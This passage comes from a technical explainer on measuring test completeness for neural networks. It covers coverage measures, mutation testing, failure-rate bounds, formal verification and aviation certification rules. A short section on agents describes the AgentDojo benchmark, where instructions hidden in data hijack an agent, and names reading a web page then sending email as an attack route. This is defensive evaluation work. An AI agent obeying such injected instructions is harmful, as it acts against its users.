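| Small photographs | about 11% | 11–12% | 25–43% | 23–40% |
| Steering a car | 16–17% | 40–65% | 56–78% | 41–69% |

Steering was the only task where choosing test inputs by coverage found more failures than choosing them at random. Its test data came from different circumstances than its training data, and Byun and colleagues think measures that favour novelty do well in that situation. Choosing inputs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them by coverage for every task, and adding coverage to uncertainty reduced the number of failures found.

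Choosing tests for coverage produced more balanced test sets for steering. Byun and colleagues compared the spread of steering angles in each test set with that of the training data, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random sets scored about 0.64 and sets chosen for coverage about 0.80. This balance could matter more than the number of failures if most failures repeat one mistake. But when Byun and colleagues retrained networks on the chosen tests, coverage gave no consistent advantage.

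### Input distribution coverage

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) combines this idea with NIST's pairs and triples. One of the paper's generative models describes small photographs with 63 useful numbers. If the range of each number is divided into 20 sections, there are more than 10<sup>81</sup> full combinations of sections, but only about 318 million triples, which combine sections from three of the numbers.

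Their method first discards test images that don't resemble the training data. Invalid images are a known problem for activation-based coverage. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) points out that an invalid input to ordinary software usually runs only the error-checking code, but in a neural network it can raise coverage like any other input. The method also ignores any number in the description that hardly changes from image to image, and removes combinations that are extremely unlikely under the generative model.

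Dola and colleagues demonstrate the method on images of simple white shapes on a black background. Their generative model learned five useful numbers, which seem to correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Each number has four sections, so there are 20 to cover. They started with four test images and discarded one because it was all black. The other three covered 11 of the 20 sections, or 55 percent. They then chose two new combinations that included the nine missing sections, and the decoder turned these into images, which raised coverage to 100 percent. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) have since developed this into a test generator that can also target rare inputs.

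A program had generated the shapes, so the researchers knew exactly which features each image contained and could run an unusually clear test of whether coverage measures variety. They compared adding images with a new feature value, such as a new size, with adding about nine times as many images with only the old values. Before coverage levelled off, the smaller but more varied addition raised it more in 585 of 750 comparisons. In one case, about 12,300 images of a new size raised coverage of triples from 60.6 to 70.9 percent, while about 221,000 more images of the old sizes raised it only to 63.2 percent.

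The method failed this test for rotation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the images varied less than the listed rotations. This seems to favour the measure, since a network given only the image can't distinguish rotations a quarter turn apart either.

The evidence that input coverage finds faults is much weaker than it looks. Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of inputs that a network gets wrong, but they built each series of test sets by adding inputs to the previous set. Adding tests can't reduce either coverage or the number of wrong answers, so a correlation close to 1 was almost guaranteed, and the number of tests would have correlated with wrong answers just as strongly.

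The experiment in which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested surprise coverage is more informative, because it also tested input distribution coverage. The results were similar. Input distribution coverage predicted the share of faults detected only with a separate curve for each network, and the typical error was then 0.18, compared with 0.17 for distance-based surprise coverage.

### Depending on a generative model

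This kind of coverage is only as good as the generative model that defines it. Developers usually train that model on the same data as the network they are testing, so both have the same gaps. If the training photographs contain no snow, the model is unlikely to learn to represent it. The filter may then reject a photograph of a snowy road as invalid, even though the ODD includes snow. The tester would lose a valuable test, and coverage could still reach 100 percent.

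Filters also differ in which inputs they accept as valid. When Dola and colleagues ran three filters on 2,000 altered photographs, the filters accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of them. The researchers recommend checking a filter's accuracy on the data in question. The choice of filter also affects running time. Filtering 10,000 digits with their preferred method took more than two hours, while all the other steps took only seconds.

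The choice of generative model has an even larger effect on how many triples there are to cover. Dola and colleagues tried several models on the same collection of small photographs, and the models had between 11 and 63 useful numbers. Dividing each number into 20 sections gives between 1.3 million and 318 million triples, before removing the unlikely ones. The same tests had significantly different coverage under different models. Testers can use one model to compare two test sets, but a coverage percentage means little unless they also report which model they used.

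The generative model itself is also hard to check. Byun and colleagues used models with 13 to 38 million parameters to measure tests for networks with fewer than one million. Some of the learned numbers have an obvious meaning, such as the size of a shape, but many don't. Dola and colleagues shrank large photographs from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels to speed up the generative model's training. A distant pedestrian could disappear at that size, and coverage would then not reflect whether the tests included one.

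An ODD and a generative model can partly make up for each other's gaps. Engineers can list snow in the ODD even if they have no photographs of it, and a generative model may pick up a variation that no engineer thought to list. Neither measure will detect a condition missing from both the ODD and the data.

### Diversity of the test set

A tester can also measure how different the inputs are from each other, without defining any bins. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, use a ready-made image network, VGG-16, to convert each test image into a list of features. If V is the table with one row of features for each image, and V<sup>T</sup> is the same table with rows and columns swapped, the geometric diversity of the test set is

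G = det(V × V<sup>T</sup>)

Here det is the determinant, and G is the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the images' lists of features. With two images and two features, the shape is a parallelogram. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square of area 1, so G is 1. Images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly alike and form a thin parallelogram of area 0.1, so G is 0.01. If two images have identical features, G is 0.

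Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar inputs that a network got wrong in similar ways, and counted each group as one fault. This count is only an estimate, but it should be closer to what testers care about than the number of wrong answers. The team then drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 natural images, and compared each measure's ranking of the sets with the ranking by number of faults.

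The rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 across four combinations of a network and a dataset, and almost all of the results were statistically significant. The correlation for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only two of 20 results were significant. Distance-based surprise coverage was no better, at −0.25 to 0.30. Geometric diversity was also faster to calculate and doesn't require running the network under test.

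Diversity was clearly the most consistent of these measures, but a correlation of about 0.3 is weak. A tester who chose the more diverse of two random test sets would often choose the one that revealed fewer faults. The random sets probably differed little in quality, as in the earlier experiments on natural images, so diversity might do better at identifying a very poor test set.

Like Neural Coverage (NLC), geometric diversity has no fixed maximum and can fall when a tester adds an image, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. It also doesn't show what is missing from a test set. For example, a set of 1,000 very different daytime photographs could score well despite including none taken at night.

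### Language models and agents

Developers of general-purpose language models rarely write down an ODD, because people use these models for almost anything. Some researchers have instead tried to list the situations in which the models are used. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford describe each scenario by its task, subject area and language. They chose 16 core scenarios and found that earlier evaluations had run the average model on only 17.9 percent of them. They raised this to 96 percent by testing 30 models.

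That figure measures coverage of a list that the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that it leaves out much of what people do with language models. A single scenario, such as answering questions about a text, is also like a very wide bin. It contains an enormous variety of inputs, and behaviour can change sharply between them. A model might answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone rephrases it.

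Agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks, are in some ways easier to describe because developers know which tools an agent has. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attackers' goals across four environments, including a workplace and a bank. The researchers combined every task with every goal within each environment, which gives 629 tests. This full pairwise coverage can reveal an attack that works only during a particular task, but it doesn't cover goals outside the 27 that an attacker might choose.

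The order of an agent's actions matters too. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps has 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tool calls. There are only 400 ordered pairs of tools, and each ten-step run contains nine consecutive pairs, so in principle 45 runs could cover them all. A developer who records which pairs the tests cover could find that no test has had the agent send an email straight after reading a web page, which is a common route for an attack. Covering every pair would not reveal a failure that depends on what the web page says, or on something the agent read eight steps earlier.

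A company that deploys an agent for one purpose can cover its operating conditions more easily than the developer of a general model can. For an agent that handles refunds, the company could list the customer's language, the type of product, the amount, the reason for the refund and the customer's permissions, then test pairs or triples of their values. It could also limit the agent to those conditions and pass other requests to a person. Coverage would then describe most of what the agent is allowed to do, although customers would still write requests in ways that nobody had listed.

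## Planted faults, failure rates and proofs

The measures so far count the items that tests cover, such as lines of code, neurons or operating conditions, and a tester can often reach 100 percent while a serious fault remains. A tester can also plant faults and check whether the tests detect them, or estimate how often the network fails in use. For some networks, a tool can prove that a particular failure never happens.

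### Planting faults in a network

A mutant is a copy of the software with a planted fault. Tests "kill" a mutant if they reveal its fault, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they kill. Network A, the correct braking network, has nine weights and biases, two of which are 0. Reversing the sign of each of the other seven, one at a time, gives seven mutants, including network B.

| Tests | Mutants killed | Reveals the fault in network C? |
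|---|---|---|
| (3,1), (1,1) | 5 of 7 | no |
| (3,1), (1,1), (1,3) | 7 of 7 | no |
| (3,1), (1,1), (1,3), (2.5,1) | 7 of 7 | yes |

The first two tests give full code coverage but leave two mutants alive. Both survivors fail only when x2 is larger than x1, so the tester has a good reason to add (1,3). That raises the mutation score to 100 percent, but the tests still miss the fault in network C, which brakes only when the difference exceeds 1.9. Reversing signs never produces a slightly wrong bias, so the tester cannot tell from the score that a test like (2.5,1) is missing.

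The score therefore depends on which faults the tester plants. A small difference, such as 44 versus 46 mutants in Kim and colleagues' review of Neural Coverage, could easily reverse if the tester planted different faults.

Developers' mistakes are also usually mislabeled data or bad settings, which training turns into wrong weights. Developers rarely reverse a weight directly. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed some mutants that change the training data or training program and others that change the trained network itself.

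To make planted faults more realistic, *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) derives 35 types of fault from three collections of real mistakes by developers. It also presents a tool that can plant 24 of them. The tool can change labels, delete part of the training data, lower the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights) or remove a layer's activation function. It then retrains the network with the fault in place.

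### Telling a fault from chance

Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two networks trained on the same data with the same settings can give different answers to the same input, even if neither contains a planted fault. A single different answer therefore doesn't show that the tests have detected a fault.

To account for variation between trainings, DeepCrime trains the original network 20 times and the mutant 20 times, then compares their accuracy on the tests. The tests kill the mutant only if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, is at least 0.5. Suppose the original networks have an average accuracy of 97 percent, and accuracy varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A mutant with an average of 96.95 percent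 has a d of 0.25 and survives, while one with an average of 96.8 percent has a d of 1 and is killed.

All this retraining is expensive. Humbatova and colleagues tried 670 mutants of five systems, which took 13,400 trainings.

Many planted faults can be mild or severe, so DeepCrime calculates a score for each type of fault over its whole range:

score = (settings that both the tests and the training data detect) / (settings that the training data detect)

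For example, the tool can delete up to 99 percent of the training data. If the training data reveal every deletion above 5 percent, but the tests reveal only those above 25 percent, the score for this type of fault is (99 − 25) / (99 − 5) = 0.79. The overall score is the average across all types.

Humbatova and colleagues checked whether the score falls when the tests get worse. For the classifiers, they made a weak test set by keeping only the inputs that the network classified with complete confidence. The table compares DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a tool that changes networks after training.

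| Task | DeepCrime, weak and full test set | DeepMutation++, weak and full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.12; 1.00 | 0.05; 0.06 |
| Recognising speakers | 0.47; 0.85 | 0.06; 0.08 |
| Steering a car | 0.00; 0.77 | 0.19; 0.20 |
| Direction of gaze | 0.62; 0.93 | 0.28; 0.33 |

DeepCrime clearly separates the weak sets from the full ones, but the weak sets were also smaller (4,813 digits instead of 10,000), which could explain part of the difference. The comparison with DeepMutation++ isn't quite fair either, because DeepMutation++ averages its score over individual inputs, so adding more inputs of the same quality doesn't raise it.

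### What a mutation score leaves out

The digit test set's score of 1.00 means that it is as sensitive to these planted faults as the training data are, but both sets could still lack the same kinds of input. If the engineers collected only examples with x1 at least as large as x2 for the braking network, a test set with the same gap could also score 1.00, even though neither set contains an input with x2 larger than x1.

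Comparing average accuracy can also miss rare failures. If a mutant misreads only stop signs with a yellow sticker, and one test image in 10,000 shows such a sign, the mutant's accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. The tests would probably not kill it, even though the image of that sign reveals the fault every time.

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) examined whether tests that detect planted faults also detect real ones. They used 86 real faults for which they had a corrected version, planted faults in each corrected version, and trained every network five times. For each test input, they calculated how often the correct network was right and the faulty one wrong.

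They used two measures of realism, coupling strength and similarity. Suppose three inputs reveal a mutant in 60, 20 and 0 percent of trainings, and reveal the real fault in 40, 20 and 80 percent. The overlap is the sum of the smaller percentage for each input, 40 + 20 + 0 = 60. Coupling strength is the overlap divided by the mutant's total of 80, which gives 0.75, so most of what reveals the mutant also reveals the real fault. Similarity is the overlap divided by the sum of the larger percentages, 60 + 20 + 80 = 160. It is only 0.375 because the third input reveals the real fault but never the mutant.

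Faults planted before training were significantly more realistic by both measures. For most types, the median coupling strength was above 0.5, but the median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Tests that kill these mutants are therefore fairly likely to reveal the real fault, but the mutants reproduce only a small part of its behaviour. They were worst at reproducing faults in the training data, which is a serious weakness because neural networks learn their behaviour from data.

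Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that planting faults before training takes about 60 to 150 times as long as changing the trained network. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, while real faulty programs often contain several.

Mutation testing is still useful for improving a test set, since a surviving mutant is a concrete example of something the tests would miss. *DeepMetis* (2021) uses surviving mutants to generate new tests that raise the mutation score. The score shows whether the tests would detect training that went wrong in one of the listed ways, but not whether the network being tested has a fault.

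### Estimating the failure rate

Developers can estimate how often a network fails by running it on inputs drawn at random from real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n successes at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

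The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

At one test a second, 3 billion tests would take about 95 years. One failure in 30,000 tests raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and bringing it back down takes about 17,000 more tests without another failure. If the developers retrain the network to fix the failure, they have a different network and must start again.

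This calculation applies to any software, since it doesn't depend on the program's structure at all. It does depend on several assumptions about the tests:

- The tests must represent real use. Suppose a fifth of use is at night, and the network fails on one night-time input in ten. Its failure rate is then 2 percent, but 30,000 daytime tests without a failure would suggest a rate below 0.01 percent.
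- The tests must be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but they show much the same stretch of road.
- The labels must be correct. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, 30,000 tests contain about 30 wrong labels, ten times the number of failures expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000.
- Conditions must stay the same. New road signs or a different camera can change the failure rate without any change to the network.

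In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider it essential to check in operation that inputs still come from the distribution identified during development. This check can warn of new conditions, but it can't measure the failure rate under them.

Cima and colleagues also warn that developers can invalidate the guarantee by evaluating several networks on the same test set. Suppose they try 20 networks, each with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, on the same 30,000 tests. Each network has a 5 percent chance of passing them all. If the networks fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To be safe, the developers should use a limit of about 6/n instead of 3/n, which doubles the number of tests needed to support the same failure rate.

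Testing can also have a serious gap even when the failure rate is low. A network could misread every stop sign with a yellow sticker and still have a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if such signs are rare enough. Developers cannot tell from the estimated rate which behaviours they have left untested. The estimate also gives all failures the same weight, so it is most informative when no failure is much worse than the others.

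### What generalisation bounds add

A generalisation bound limits a network's failure rate on new inputs using its results on the training data. The 3/n rule can't do this, because training chose the weights to fit those very examples. The solution is to treat training as a choice among all the networks it could have produced. If there are H of them, and the chosen one makes no mistakes on n training examples, its failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most

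(ln H + 3) / n

With only one possible network, ln H is 0 and the formula is the 3/n rule again. With 20, it gives the 6/n above.

The formula gives weak limits because H is enormous. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). If each takes 32 bits, there are 2<sup>416,000</sup> possible networks, and ln H is about 288,000. A million training examples would then limit the failure rate to 29 percent, whereas 299 tests from a separate test set could show a rate below 1 percent. For a network with 2.5 million parameters, the formula gives a useless limit of more than 100 percent.

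The bound is much lower for a network with a short description. If developers could write the whole network in 10,000 bits, using a code chosen before they saw the data, a million examples would limit the failure rate to about 0.7 percent. This helps explain why simple networks tend to generalise well. But developers who can spare the data for a separate test set will usually get a stronger guarantee by using one. The bound also holds only if future inputs resemble the training data, so it can't reveal conditions missing from that data.

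### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tools either prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region, or find a counterexample. Most of the best ones calculate limits on each neuron's activation, layer by layer. Suppose x1 is between 4 and 5 and x2 is between 1 and 2. In the braking network, x1 − x2 is between 2 and 4, so h1 is between 2 and 4 and h2 is 0. Network A's output, h1 + h2 − 1, is between 1 and 3. This is always above 0, so the network brakes for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

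The limits aren't always precise enough. If both readings are between 1 and 2, they differ by at most 1 and the vehicle must not brake. Here h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 1, so the calculation allows an output as high as 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which would mean braking. But h1 and h2 can't both be positive, so the output can't actually reach 1.

The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, h2 is 0 and the output is at most 0. If x2 is larger, h1 is 0 and the output is again at most 0. This proves that the network never brakes in this region. For network C, a tool that checked the region where x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1 would find a counterexample such as (2.5, 1), without anyone having to think of that test.

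With n undecided neurons, there can be up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases. A tool can avoid most of them if it calculates tighter limits, because it doesn't need to split neurons that the limits show are always on or always off in the region.

### A collision-avoidance network

In 2023, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used the verification tool Marabou to analyse the Boeing collision-avoidance network that Cofer describes. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and one output that sets how fast the aircraft turns. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulation and receives rewards or penalties. Before this analysis, the network had flown in a controlled experiment with two real aircraft.

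The researchers defined six encounters and the response they expected in each. The network responded as expected in only one, turning away from a nearby aircraft flying in the same direction. It failed, for example, to turn away from an oncoming aircraft.

They also examined what happens when the aircraft are 2,000 metres apart, the minimum separation in training. If both fly at the same speed, the distance shrinks when the network's turn over the next second is larger than the difference between the two headings. The network can turn by at most 3 degrees a second, so its choice matters only when that difference is between −3 and 3 degrees. If the difference is 1 degree, for example, flying straight keeps the aircraft from getting closer, but a 2-degree turn brings them closer. The researchers tried a range of angles to the other aircraft, and at every one Marabou found a case in which the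 network could have kept the distance from shrinking but did not.

They suspect that the training simulation rarely reached these situations, so the network had too little experience of them. The analysis therefore pointed to a probable gap in the training data, which code coverage can't reveal. Developers could also add the counterexamples to the training data.

The confirmed property has limits too. Marabou accepts only linear relations between inputs, so the researchers had to fix the angle to the aircraft's destination in each analysis, and a proof for one angle doesn't automatically hold for others. Each proof also covers only the network's response at a single moment, not the whole encounter.

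*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combines limits on the network's outputs with limits on how the aircraft can move, and works out every way an encounter could develop. Some networks proved safe under these assumptions, but allowing the aircraft to move more freely could make unsafe encounters possible. A related study, *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019), found thousands of inputs for which the networks gave unsafe advice.

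### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition for verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had built in only two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

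The problems differed greatly in the size of both the network and the region to check.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | safety properties over ranges of five flight inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | whether tiny changes to a photograph can alter the answer |
| Classifiers for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | the same |
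| VGG-16 | 138 million | the same, changing anything from one pixel to all of them |

No single network size marks the limit of what can be proved, because a proof about changes to one input pixel of a large network can be easier than a proof about the whole input range of a small one. Only 18 of the problems used VGG-16. The transformers had two or three layers and about 60 percent accuracy, so they are far from the models behind today's chatbots.

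Even medium-sized image classifiers can be difficult to verify. One set of problems used six networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. The verification tool α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems, 10,000 per network, and failed to settle 2,994. One network classified 83.5 percent of its photographs correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66 percent that the answer would stay correct under every tiny change allowed.

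The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs with their answers, which would make mistakes easier to catch.

A proof can settle whether a property holds across a continuous range of inputs, which no finite set of tests can do, but somebody has to state the property first. For the fan network, an engineer could require the setting never to exceed 50 when both sensors read at most 100, and a tool would find that the setting reaches 100 when both read 100. For a network that recognises pedestrians, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers can instead ask whether small changes to a particular photograph alter the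 network's answer. Each proof then covers a small region around one photograph, and the engineers still have to decide which photographs to include.

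## What aviation and automotive rules ask for instead

Aviation authorities have not chosen a single measure to replace code coverage for neural networks. Developers still have to measure coverage of the inference code where the software standard requires it, but the authorities look for evidence about learned behaviour mainly in the data and the operating conditions. In Europe, EASA wrote general guidance first and is now turning it into rules. In the United States, the FAA has started with individual products. A joint standard meant to suit both authorities is behind schedule.

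### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. According to the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it covers all planned work to establish with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a learning process. The finished network must also meet its requirements and cope with new inputs. Ordinary development assurance traces written requirements down to the code. Learning assurance adds a second series of steps, in which developers collect data, train the network and check the result.

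EASA set out the details in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it works alongside one and can act under supervision. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels (DALs). For now, EASA accepts machine learning only in items that need no more than DAL C, or DAL D if the network learns from unlabelled data.

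The concept paper contains dozens of numbered objectives. These are the ones that bear most directly on whether testing is complete:

| Objective | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | Set a limit on how badly the network may do on new data, then check that limit with the test set |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained network's performance on the test set |
| LM-10 | Test the trained network against its requirements |
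| LM-12 | Check that ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't upset the output anywhere in the operational design domain (ODD) |
| LM-13 | Test adverse conditions, inputs from outside the expected distribution and adversarial inputs |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained network is complete |
| IMP-12 | Confirm the same for the network together with its surrounding data processing |

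DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 take over the role of structural coverage analysis. DO-178C places coverage analysis under "verification of verification", or checking whether the tests were good enough. EASA uses the same phrase for DM-08 and LM-16, and gives them the familiar purpose of supporting confidence that the network has no unintended behaviour.

The objectives are very general. EASA is more specific in the "anticipated means of compliance", where it describes the evidence it expects to accept. For DM-08, this evidence includes test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". For LM-16, it includes an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

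The requirement about pairs of parameters is only hard to meet if it means pairs of values, such as heavy rain with low sun, because every test has a value for each parameter and so involves every pair of parameters.

Under this interpretation, LM-16 requires developers to list the combinations that the tests reached and to evaluate the network's performance on each one. This can reveal a weakness that an average hides. For example, a network could be right on 99 percent of 10,000 test images but wrong on half of the 60 that combine rain with low sun.

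EASA doesn't say how many tests each pair of values needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate for a pair is below 1 in 100, developers need 299 independent tests of that pair without a failure. Two parameters with five values each have 25 pairs, so they would need at least 25 × 299 = 7,475 tests. That is feasible for many systems, although a failure that depends on three conditions could still go unnoticed.

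DM-08 calls for test data that is both complete and representative, but these goals can also conflict. Suppose rain coincides with low sun in one flight hour out of 1,000. A representative set of 10,000 tests then contains about ten with that combination, too few to measure performance in those conditions reliably. If the developers add 289 more, the set becomes more complete but less representative, and its overall error rate no longer estimates the error rate in service. To avoid this, they can keep two separate test sets or weight each result by how often its conditions occur.

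The limits on performance with new data, which Bezzecchi and colleagues call quantifiable generalisation bounds, are harder to make useful. For large networks, simple bounds are so loose that confirming them adds almost nothing to the test result. EASA expected to refine this part of the guidance with help from MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA has since published the project's final report.

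EASA warns that if developers change the data or the training because of poor test results, the old test set may no longer be valid, and they may need a new independent one. This could be expensive, but otherwise the developers could keep adjusting the network until it happened to pass.

EASA also adapts the usual treatment of deactivated code. It says developers who buy a ready-made network should identify the functions they don't need and prepare to deactivate them. In ordinary software, they can often block the code for an unwanted function, but a network's functions share weights. If a network recognises both aircraft and birds, an engineer can suppress the "bird" output, but the neurons that respond to birds may still affect the score for "aircraft".

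EASA expects the existing software guidance to be enough for the inference code, perhaps with additions for things like memory management. Developers of a DAL C system would therefore still measure statement coverage. They would also have to repeat the performance evaluation on the version of the network that will run on the aircraft, because converting the network to that version can change its outputs.

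### From guidance to European rules

EASA's concept paper is guidance, which the agency has so far applied to individual projects through special conditions. EASA is now preparing binding rules, partly because of the EU's AI Act. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, the Act mostly doesn't apply directly to civil aviation or motor vehicles, and relies on each sector's legislation to incorporate its requirements.

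EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations would have to define the operational domain of each AI system, show that their training, validation and test data accurately represent it, and keep the datasets independent of each other. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be, and it doesn't allow a system to keep learning in operation.

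EASA had not adopted these rules by September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March and EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will then connect the general requirements to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation.

EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Complete test conditions will be harder to define for these systems, because a reinforcement learning system's own actions affect which situations it meets next. One example of this difficulty is the Boeing collision-avoidance network, whose training probably included too few of some encounters.

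Some pilots want stricter limits than EASA's. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing and decisions people can't understand or trace, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most large neural networks, however well their developers tested them. EASA's approach could allow such networks if other evidence and safeguards make up for the limited insight into how they work.

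### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from real products before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it tells developers to use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, and to begin with less critical functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA plans to limit the first approvals to learned AI.

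When existing rules don't answer a question about a design, the FAA and the developer can settle it in an issue paper, which records how the developer will show that the product complies. This is quick, but the answers don't automatically apply to anyone else's product.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics that it wants developers to turn into requirements for each machine-learning system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them.

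| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
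| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole domain of valid inputs |

Data completeness is the closest of these to a coverage measure. In the braking example, the engineers collected only cases in which x1 was at least as large as x2, so half of the valid inputs had no data. A check for data completeness would have exposed this gap before they trained the network.

However, the FAA's description doesn't specify how finely the data must cover the domain. For two sensor readings, each between 0 and 10, a developer could divide the domain into 100 cells or 10,000. For a camera, "the domain of valid values" is unclear, so the developer would have to define it through conditions such as distance and visibility, and could leave out one that matters.

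The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is also narrower than the usual one, which includes any behaviour the requirements don't specify. If behaviour is unintended only when it happens outside the ODD, then network B's failure to brake at (1,3) counts as intended, because both readings are ordinary ones inside the ODD. The FAA surely doesn't want to approve such a network, but the failure would have to be detected by measuring precision or expected error. Both measurements depend on whether the data include cases like (1,3), which makes data completeness very important.

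### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The best-documented American case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests good cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a trial because it is not very critical. It only advises the pilot, who decides what to do, and its design assurance level is D.

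Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that described the network's design and ODD, the data and how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, tools and settings. It also included test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment.

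The case shows that a neural network can fit within existing American procedures. It offers less guidance on how to replace structural coverage, because DO-178C doesn't require that coverage at DAL D. The FAA and Collins could concentrate on data and performance without deciding what should replace statement coverage or MC/DC.

This network was probably also easier to test than most. The algorithm it replaced could presumably calculate the right answer for any input, so the developers could generate tests wherever the ODD looked thinly covered, without needing people to label them. A developer whose network recognises pedestrians has no such algorithm.

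### Two networks that read airport signs

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to reach a higher level with a different system, which finds and reads airport signs in camera images. They first argued that it could meet the DAL D requirements, again by treating the trained network as a detailed requirement.

DAL C adds the standard's objectives for detailed requirements and statement coverage. In a 2023 follow-up, Dmitriev and colleagues therefore used two dissimilar networks that both read the signs, a kind of redundancy aircraft designers have long used. The rules for aircraft systems can allow a DAL C function to depend on two parts that each meet only DAL D, if the parts are sufficiently independent. The researchers also strengthened their data management.

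The whole system can then reach DAL C while each network stays at a level where the difficult objectives don't apply. This is a legitimate use of the rules and may well make the system safer, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone has tested what each network learned.

The benefit also depends on whether the networks fail on different images. Suppose each one misreads the sign in 1 image out of 100, and the system gives an answer only when both agree. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on only 1 image in 10,000, and they might not make the same mistake. But if the second network also misreads half of the images that the first one misreads, both are wrong on 1 image in 200.

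Networks with different designs can easily share failures if they learn from similar data. For example, if neither training set contains signs partly covered by snow, both networks may misread them. The argument for redundancy therefore depends on good data management, and developers should measure how often the networks fail together instead of assuming that different designs make them independent.

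### The joint standard, ED-324 / ARP6983

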